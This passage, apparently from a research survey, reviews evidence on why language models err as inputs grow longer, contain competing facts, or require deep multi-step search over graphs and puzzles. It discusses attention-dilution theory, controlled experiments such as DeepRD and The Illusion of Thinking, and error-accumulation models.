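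Kim and colleagues avoided much of the mismatch by starting with the text. They took the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and had Llama 3 70B extract a graph from each one, so that the graph would cover the sentence. An automatic consistency check removed less than 2% of the pairs and left 5.85 million for training. T5-large performed better when trained on these pairs than when trained on the other datasets, including on GenWiki's human-written test set. The new dataset also has many more relations and entities than most of the others, so cleaner pairs may not account for the whole improvement.

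Training on noisy pairs can be worse than no training. Llama 2 scored 17.32 BLEU on WebNLG 2017 without fine-tuning, but only 5.26 after training on EventNarrative, 7.21 after TEKGEN and 9.99 after GraphNarrative. Mistral showed the same pattern. He et al. attribute this to differences between the datasets and the benchmarks. A model that has learned to write like Wikipedia would lose BLEU even if it added nothing false, so the scores support the case against noisy data less directly than the human counts do.

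Noisy training pairs explain only some of the errors in recent systems. Nemotron-3-Ultra was not fine-tuned on WebNLG, so its tendency to elaborate must come from its general training or from the prompt. Unsupported training text also cannot explain why T5-large's omission rate rises on larger graphs, because it learned the task from WebNLG texts that were supposed to state every triple.

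## Experiments that separate length from competing content

T5-large's rising omission rate may also come from how the model processes its input. Each extra triple lengthens the input and adds competing content, meaning material that resembles the fact the model needs and can draw attention away from it. Benchmarks such as WebNLG cannot separate these effects because both grow with the graph. Most experiments that separate them use a simpler task, in which a model answers a question using one or a few facts from a long input. Researchers keep the facts and the question the same and change only the surrounding text.

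### How attention divides among items

Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. A model has many attention heads. Each one gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the head is looking for, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If each item is a single token, the weight on the needed fact is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

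where s* is the score of the needed fact and the sum runs over the scores s_j of all other items.

Suppose the needed fact scores 4 points higher than every other item. With n other items, its weight is 1 / (1 + n × e^(−4)), or 0.85 for 10 other items, 0.35 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. A rival with the same score as the needed fact counts as much as 55 ordinary items. If the two are alone, each gets half the weight. Adding the rival to 10 ordinary items lowers the needed fact's weight from 0.85 to 0.46.

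The fact's advantage would have to rise from 4 to 8.6 to keep its weight at 0.85 when the number of other items grows from 10 to 1,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that guaranteeing a fixed weight takes an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Real scores vary, so a long input is also more likely to contain an item that scores high by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the needed fact's score must grow at least as fast as the square root of log N for accuracy to hold, where N is the number of items that seriously compete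 with that fact. N can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention scores in a standard model stay within a fixed range however long the input is, so the weight on any one token must eventually shrink toward zero as the input grows. They trained a small model to pick the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as the sets grew.

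The proof doesn't establish when this starts to matter in practice. When Gemma 7B processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between an attention head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.8. A head with that gap can put at most about 8% of its weight on one token. But the gap reached 33 in some heads, enough to single out one token among trillions. The theory therefore allows for both explanations, since many weak competitors can dilute attention as much as a few strong ones. Experiments are needed to determine which of them causes errors at ordinary lengths.

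### Losses when the added text is hidden

The main argument that length itself lowers output quality comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted filler between the two. The problems came from tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). In a fourth task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables, and the model had to add three of them.

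To check whether the models could still find the evidence, the researchers separately asked them to recite it word for word. With general-knowledge questions extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than on the short versions. The filler in this test was essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, which could have distracted the model even if it had found the evidence.

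To rule this out, Du and colleagues hid the filler. They blocked attention to every filler token but kept the position numbers, so the model read only the evidence and the question, with a gap between them. Accuracy, in percent, still fell:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
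| Mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The smallest loss was 7.9 points, for Mistral on programming. No competing content was visible to the models, so Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers performance.

Visible blank space gave a similar result for these two models, with losses of at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the blank space came before both the evidence and the question, so the distance between the two was not the only cause.

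Larger commercial models coped better with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude lost 68 points on general knowledge but no more than 6 on any other task. (Its results for variable sums and programming are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error.)

One result suggests that hiding text itself hurts performance. On programming, Llama lost 19.4 points with 30,000 visible blank tokens but 50 points with 30,000 hidden ones. If hiding the filler only removed a distraction, the loss should have been smaller.

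### Neutral text and rival statements

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) used a simpler task with more controls. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or consisted of statements in the same format, with subjects drawn at random from 51 nouns. In some trials, Liu also hid the neutral text, as Du and colleagues had done.

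Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly with neutral text at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. It answered only 11% to 21% correctly with same-format statements at the same lengths. Three other small models also did well with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens, but a fifth, OLMo-2-1B, had already fallen to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

Because Liu drew the subjects at random, some statements gave a different code for the noun in the question. These rival values caused most of the loss in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly when there was no rival value, but 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Statements in the same format about other nouns did little harm. When Liu added up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in results.

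However, a perfect reader could not answer these questions either. If the text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one of them as correct, the best a reader can do is give each an equal chance. Liu measured loss in nats, the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct code became than in the short input. With k rival values, even an ideal reader has an average loss of ln(k + 1). The table compares this minimum with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens:

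| Number of rival values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Unavoidable loss | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

Roughly half of the loss was therefore unavoidable. At 32,000 tokens the inputs had about 50 rival values on average, which gives a minimum loss of about 3.9 nats, and the measured median was 4.76. The large fall in accuracy results mostly from contradictory inputs and is much weaker evidence of how well the model can find a fact.

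Competing values also reduce accuracy when the question has a right answer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025, cited by Liu) describes a test in which a key's value changes repeatedly and the model has to give the latest one. Accuracy fell toward zero linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

Liu's objection to hidden text applies even without rival values. Hiding tokens while keeping their position numbers leaves a large gap in position between the evidence and the question, which models do not encounter in training. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible barely lowered it. So the loss from hiding text does not measure the effect of length, at least in this model. Hiding the text had a much weaker effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

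Liu also repeated the hidden-text experiment on general-knowledge questions and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens in two models, much like those reported by Du and colleagues. With 4,096 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B had these scores:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Hidden text | 53.9% |
| Visible blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space did by far the most harm, so it is not a neutral filler, and the losses that Du and colleagues measured with it may not come from length. Their results with essays are stronger evidence of a length effect, because essays contain no rival values for a list of variables. About 7,000 tokens of essays lowered Llama's accuracy on variable sums by 59 points, but its ability to recite the evidence fell by only 8. Liu reports no visible-text results for general knowledge beyond 4,096 tokens, and none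 for calculation. The two papers are compatible if a long neutral input makes it harder for a model to work with facts but not to find them.

### Attention as a predictor of failure

Liu also measured attention directly. For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that gave the most weight to the evidence in a short input, then recorded their average weight on it in 126,473 trials. This average was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short inputs and fell to between 0.17 and 0.31 when the evidence was among statements in the same format.

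The logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This would explain how a model can seem unaffected by added material and then fail suddenly.

The relationship between attention and errors depends heavily on the rival values. Without them, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, partly because performance fell little. Liu never changed the attention weights to see whether the answers changed, so the results don't prove that lost attention caused the errors. All five models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the attention results come from one artificial task.

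### Chroma's test of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers a wider range of models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. It published the code for its tests.

In the main experiments, Chroma's researchers kept a question and its answer fixed and varied the amount of text around the answer. Performance fell with length across the models, and fell faster when the answer shared less of its meaning with the question. This does not clearly support Du and colleagues, because longer inputs also had more competing content. The filler was real essays and research papers, and the researchers had written many of the answers to match common topics in them. Among the essays, models found an answer on an unrelated topic more easily than one that blended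 in, but among the papers the topic made little difference.

The researchers then planted competing statements. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One competing statement gave a college professor's advice, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. Unlike with Liu's rival values, a careful reader could still find the correct answer. Adding one competing statement lowered performance, adding four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Chroma's results therefore suggest that input length and competing statements each make the other more harmful.

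All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which changed neither its length nor its topic. Neither length nor competing content easily explains this result, and Chroma does not offer a mechanism for it or for any of its other results.

### Passages at a fixed length

Several experiments avoid the problem of neutral filler by keeping the total length constant. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) started with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia passages, two to four of which contained the needed facts. They removed some of the passages without those facts and lengthened the remaining passages with text from the articles they came from, keeping the needed facts in about the same place.

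Most models scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, although Qwen2 showed little change. When the extra passages were random instead of related to the question, the larger models improved as documents were added, so the number of documents was not harmful in itself.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept both the length and the number of passages fixed. Each input had one passage with the answer and 19 that a search program had ranked as most relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. They then swapped 15 of the 19 for passages with a much lower ranking. The share of exactly correct answers was:

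| Model | Answer passage only | 19 close competitors | 4 close, 15 distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The swap recovered only 6.0 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost. Qwen's gain could be due to chance, and it disappeared with longer passages. Competition therefore had some effect, but either the length and number of passages caused the rest of the loss, or the four remaining close competitors were enough to cause most of the loss.

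The second possibility is plausible in light of Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, which varied length and content independently. The filler was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, random Wikipedia passages, or passages related to the question that did not contain its answer. The table shows accuracy at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per cell. Natural Questions needs a single fact, while HotpotQA needs several facts combined:

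| Model and questions | Repeated sentences | Random passages | Related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Natural Questions | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 | 57.5 → 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 | 74.0 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 82.5 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 93.0 → 91.5 | 94.0 → 91.5 | 88.0 → 77.5 |
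| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 49.0 | 67.0 → 48.0 |

Adding length without competing content does little harm only for some models and tasks. The Natural Questions results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B support Liu: repeated text lowered their scores by 2 points or less, while related passages lowered them by 10 to 20. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5 points when the added text was only repeated sentences, and so did Llama 3.1 8B when it had to combine facts.

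A small share of competing content caused more than half of the accuracy loss. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 87.0% to 72.5% when related passages made up a tenth of the filler, and to 62.0% when they made up all of it. Attention scores explain this pattern. In this model's most relevant heads, the answer passage scored 7 to 10 points higher than repeated sentences, the other kind of filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than related passages. The average gap between the two kinds of filler was 5.8 points, so by the softmax formula, one token of related text draws as much attention as about 340 tokens of repeated text.

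Competition alone, however, has difficulty explaining another test by Gao and colleagues. They shortened inputs of about 130,000 tokens step by step, removing either the related passages or the random ones. Accuracy rose equally in both cases until about 47,000 tokens remained. In the inputs that lost only random passages, the related text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. If the related passages were taking nearly all the attention, removing the random ones should have helped very little. They conclude that once an input contains a fair amount of competing content, most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter length.

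### Records at a fixed length

Passages of prose are only a rough guide to tables. A closer test by Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked for a value from one of them. Only the other 299 records changed between conditions:

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same domain, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
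| Same format, different entity | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entity with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Records in the same format did the most harm, even though their entities had quite different names. But the effect is uncertain, because only Claude's drop was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 points. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, appeared to drop to about 85%, but its server rejected 96% of the requests.

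This test partly fills a gap in Liu's. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more in Liu's test contained at least one rival value, so Liu could not measure the effect of shared format alone in long inputs. Together, the two tests suggest that same-format entries about other entities are nearly harmless in short inputs but may cause some errors when there are hundreds of them.

Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on bank transaction logs with 25 to 500 entries, one of which contained an error, such as a wrong balance or a duplicated payment. Accuracy fell sharply as the log grew. Letting the models write out their reasoning helped with short logs but hardly at all with long ones. The test resembles real work with tables, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competing content, because a longer log also has more entries to check.

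### Implications for graphs and tables

In a graph or a table, almost every entry resembles the others. With the fact (Alder House, owner, Northgate Estates) as the one the model needs, the possible competitors fall into three groups:

| Shared with the needed fact | Example | Where it is common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation only | (Mill House, owner, Ana Reis) | Columns of a table | Little harm in short inputs, some among 300 records |
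| Subject only | (Alder House, city, Leeds) | Star-shaped graphs, rows of a table | Not measured in these experiments |
| Subject and relation | (Alder House, owner, Bridge Holdings) | Lists of values, outdated records | Severe harm, part of it unavoidable |

The unmeasured group is the most common in WebNLG and in restaurant records, where most facts describe the same thing. There is some evidence for the last group from graph-to-text generation, where the fine-tuned system P2 did worse on graphs with such pairs, like the album with two record labels. Both values were true and the text had to state both, so these inputs, unlike Liu's, were not contradictory.

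Attention scores allow a rough estimate of the size at which competition should begin to matter, although nobody has tested it on graphs. If the other triples compete about as strongly as the related passages in the study by Gao and colleagues, they score 2 to 3 points below the needed triple. The needed triple would then receive 55% to 77% of the attention in a graph of seven triples and 7% to 17% in a graph of 100. Its share would drop below 35%, the level at which Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail, between 15 and 40 triples. These figures combine measurements from two models on two other tasks, so they suggest a range of sizes to test rather than a limit.

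If the estimate is roughly right, WebNLG's graphs are too small for competition for attention to be the main cause of errors on them. The prompted models omitted about the same share of facts at every graph size, which is consistent with this. T5-large omitted a larger share as graphs grew, so either its attention separates triples less well or the rise has another cause.

Writing a text from a graph also differs from answering a question because the model needs every fact in turn. Facts already covered also compete with those not yet stated, and the model has to keep track of which ones remain. Chroma ran a simple test of this kind, asking models to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words that were identical except for one. Performance fell across the models as the sequence grew. Some outputs stopped too early, while others repeated the common word until they reached the length limit. Copying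 requires no choice of order or wording, so content planning cannot explain these errors. However, the input and output grew together, and the identical words made it easy to lose count.

A direct test for graph-to-text generation would keep the number of triples and tokens fixed and change only how the triples overlap. One input could give 20 facts about one building, another the heights of 20 buildings, and a third 20 facts with no subject or relation in common. The per-fact omission rate should be lowest for the third input if competition causes omissions, and about the same for all three if length does.

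## Experiments and theory on graph depth and multi-step search

In most tests of length and competing content, the model needed only one fact or a few. Answering a question from a graph or database often takes a chain of facts, and the model may have to try several routes before one reaches the goal.

### Lookahead and branches

In both of the graphs below, the task is to find the path from Ana Reis to Lisbon. Her employer is invented.

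| Chain | Two branches |
|---|---|
| (Ana Reis, birthplace, Porto) | (Ana Reis, birthplace, Porto) |
| (Porto, country, Portugal) | (Porto, country, Portugal) |
| (Portugal, capital, Lisbon) | (Portugal, capital, Lisbon) |
| | (Ana Reis, employer, Reis Studio) |
| | (Reis Studio, city, Leeds) |
| | (Leeds, country, United Kingdom) |

Breadth-first search explores a graph in rounds, finding all nodes one step from the start, then all nodes two steps away, and so on. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measure lookahead as the number of rounds until the search either reaches the goal or leaves only one possible first step.

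In the chain, the search finds only Porto in the first round, so the path must begin there. The lookahead is 1, and it would still be 1 if the chain had a thousand links. In the other graph, the search finds Porto and Reis Studio in the first round, Portugal and Leeds in the second, and Lisbon and the United Kingdom in the third. It becomes clear only in the third round that Porto was the right first step, so the lookahead is 3. If Reis Studio had no outgoing links, the search would find only Portugal in the second round, and the lookahead would be 2.

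The number of branches is the number of links leaving the start, which is one for the chain and two for the other graph. More branches make a lucky guess less likely and leave more to search.

The graphs in the experiment by Rameshkumar and colleagues have numbers for nodes and no labels on their links, so there are no labels to help guess which link leads to the target. In a labeled graph, a person might guess that a birthplace in Porto is more likely to lead to Lisbon than a job in Leeds.

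### Accuracy at long lookaheads

By 2025, models trained to reason step by step, known as reasoning models, could solve nearly all the hard path-finding problems in an older benchmark, NLGraph. OpenAI's o3-mini found a valid path 99% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models. But the average lookahead of these problems is low, at most about 1.8 as calculated by Rameshkumar and colleagues.

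They therefore built DeepRD, a new set of 2,220 problems. Their generator draws a path of the chosen length from start to goal and adds false branches of about the same length. It then attaches more nodes at random, undoing any addition that would shorten the lookahead, and shuffles the node numbers. The problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, with ten problems for each combination.

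Every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero or close to it. R1 and o3-mini reached longer lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o before failing, and all the models failed at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. The paper reports the drop at lookaheads of about 100 to 200. The full o3 model, which the researchers tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. Each combination of lookahead and branch count had only ten problems, so a single answer changes a score by 10 percentage points and the exact shape of the curves is uncertain.

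The researchers also turned the graphs into proofs in everyday language. Each link became a sentence such as "If someone is movo, they are retil", with made-up adjectives, and the model had to name only the next step. Accuracy fell earlier in this version, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, and then settled near chance, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four.

Search was only part of the difficulty, because accuracy also fell on long chains, which have no wrong turns. When the researchers listed a chain's links in path order, all models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability was the limit, since a model that ran out of room to write would have failed in either order. The result also fits a narrower explanation, that competing content causes the errors. When the links are shuffled, the model has to pick one link out of hundreds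 that look alike at each step.

R1's written reasoning supports the narrower explanation. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, it had overlooked a link at an intermediate step, and in 5 it had missed one of the links leaving the start. Of 20 other cases in which R1 gave a wrong path, 16 involved an invented link. After such an error, the reasoning was usually consistent but continued along the wrong branch.

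The design also confounds lookahead with graph size. The generator uses at least one node for every step of every branch, so a lookahead of 100 with 16 branches requires at least 1,601 nodes. Harder problems therefore also contain longer lists of similar links. Adding short dead ends to the graphs with small lookaheads would equalize the number of links and separate the effect of lookahead from that of size.

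### How often real graphs are this deep

Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured lookahead in real data. In ogbl-wikikg2, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, and in a pooled group of 24 other datasets, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile of node pairs, so only about one pair in a hundred is beyond the point where accuracy began to drop. Branching may be a more common difficulty, because some of the real datasets have nodes with thousands of outgoing links and the tests used at most 16.

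For proofs, they used the number of lines instead of lookahead. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, which would put about half of the proofs in or beyond the range where the models failed. This comparison is weaker than the one for graphs, because a 16-line proof seldom requires exploring several routes for 16 steps before choosing the first line. The graph comparison is also imperfect, since randomly chosen pairs of nodes differ from the questions people ask.

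### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had already reported a similar fall on puzzles. The researchers, at Apple, chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
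| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek R1 with V3, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it.

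The models at first wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. R1 and o3-mini also wrote less at long lookaheads on DeepRD, and neither paper establishes why the models do this.

On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium ones, it tended to reach the correct solution late. On the largest, it often settled early on a wrong answer and used up the remaining tokens without correcting it.

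Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry it out. Failure also did not depend simply on the number of moves. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves).

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen argues that the models reached their output token limit, or stopped early because they predicted they would. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full list of moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper.

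The limit on output length doesn't explain the main fall, which began at seven or eight disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Cutting a list short is also different from making a wrong move. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before any limit.

Lawsen correctly objected that the original paper counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these cases, but pointed out that the models they tested had already failed at three pairs.

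That early failure seems specific to the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, or with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

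Moving 100 pairs takes about 200 crossings but almost no search. One pair can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time, so the same two crossings repeat. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few safe moves and no such simple pattern. In this puzzle, the amount of search predicted failure much better than the number of moves did.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were too few trials for a precise rate. The models could clearly produce the method, but this does not mean they could have written out all 32,767 moves correctly. Earlier tests had already found that supplying the method in the prompt was not enough. A system that can run code, though, can solve the puzzle by running the program.

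Splitting the task was less successful. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks. Two copies of the model in dialogue struggled from four disks onward, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. Output limits cannot explain these failures because each answer was short, but splitting the puzzle does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right.

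### Small errors over many steps

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain such falls without assuming that reasoning collapses. In their account, a model's attention is always slightly off, and the small errors add up as the task gets longer. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. With some assumptions about how the errors vary, they derive a formula for accuracy:

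a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table shows this curve for r = 1/10,000. The second row assumes a constant and independent chance of error at each step, set to give the same accuracy at length 100:

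| Length of task | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that add up | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Independent errors | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

When errors add up, models make almost no mistakes on short tasks, but as tasks get longer, accuracy falls faster than it would if errors were independent. A developer who tested only up to length 50 would see little sign of this drop.

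Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well in nearly every case, while the independent-error formula did not. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a simple rule for each move, and the model had to write only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still fell as the formula predicted. The clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model may have used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted again when the prompt prescribed one method.

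Raju and Netrapalli also tested a remedy based on this explanation. For multiplication, they had the model write each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit and makes the digits easier to tell apart. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi appears to fall more suddenly than it does because it is plotted against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so going from seven disks to nine raises the total from 127 to 511. On the upper curve in the table, accuracy falls from 63% to 6% as the number of steps rises from 100 to 400. That fourfold increase corresponds to about two extra disks, so the same decline would look abrupt if plotted by number of disks.

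In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) describe the fall in accuracy as abrupt. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a threshold. But they define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the change is sudden. They also treat an abrupt fall as a sign that a model relies on shallow patterns, although under their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move also produces a steep fall.

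Accumulated noise doesn't explain everything. If it were the only cause, the first error in the Tower of Hanoi should come after a similar number of moves however many disks there are. In the results of Shojaee and colleagues, Claude's first error came after about 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The formula also doesn't predict that a model will write less reasoning on harder problems.

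### What one pass through a network can compute

Long paths should also be hard for language models in theory, because a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). In each layer, every position in the input can collect information from other positions, but only information that earlier layers have worked out. Following a path in which each link depends on the previous one therefore takes several layers in succession.

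A network can follow a chain in fewer layers by doubling the distance it covers with each layer. Suppose each position in the chain starts with a record of the next position. The first layer can use the next position's record to find what lies two steps ahead. The second layer extends this to four steps and the third to eight, so ten layers cover 1,024 steps. The number of layers still has to grow with the logarithm of the chain's length.

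Merrill and Sabharwal, whose work Raju and Netrapalli cite, proved in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows in this way can decide whether a graph connects two nodes. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this for graphs of every size.

The result doesn't predict the size at which a given model will fail. With perfect doubling, 32 layers would be enough for any chain that fits in a prompt, so depth alone doesn't explain the failures at a lookahead of 100. Models may never learn such an efficient method. Rameshkumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed to learn to search graphs with large lookaheads, and larger models did no better.

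Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Once it has written that Ana Reis was born in Porto, it only has to look up Porto's country. Given enough written steps, the length of the path the model can follow no longer depends on the number of layers.

The drawback is a long text with many chances for error. Following every branch to the full lookahead takes about as many link lookups as the lookahead times the number of branches. Suppose each lookup succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently, and any error spoils the answer. At a lookahead of 100, accuracy would be 82% with two branches, 67% with four and 20% with sixteen. This estimate overstates the effect of errors, since a mistake on a false branch may do no harm, but it shows why models would fail sooner on graphs with more branches.

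### PredicateLongBench

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, July 2026) benchmarked newer models on searches through lists of about 128,000 tokens, made up of random letter strings, or "words". In the simplest task, the model had to find five consecutive words that each matched a given pattern of letters. In the main task, it had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order, which requires comparing each word with the next.

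The researchers then made the tasks harder in several ways without making the list longer. The percentages below are for each model's high reasoning setting, with up to 16,000 tokens of output:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words matching patterns | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| The same, asking for every such sequence | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
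| Longest alphabetical sequence | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Five in order, with 8 scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five in order, with the near misses grouped near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

(All of Opus's failures on the simplest task were refusals, so its apparent gain in the second row is not real.)

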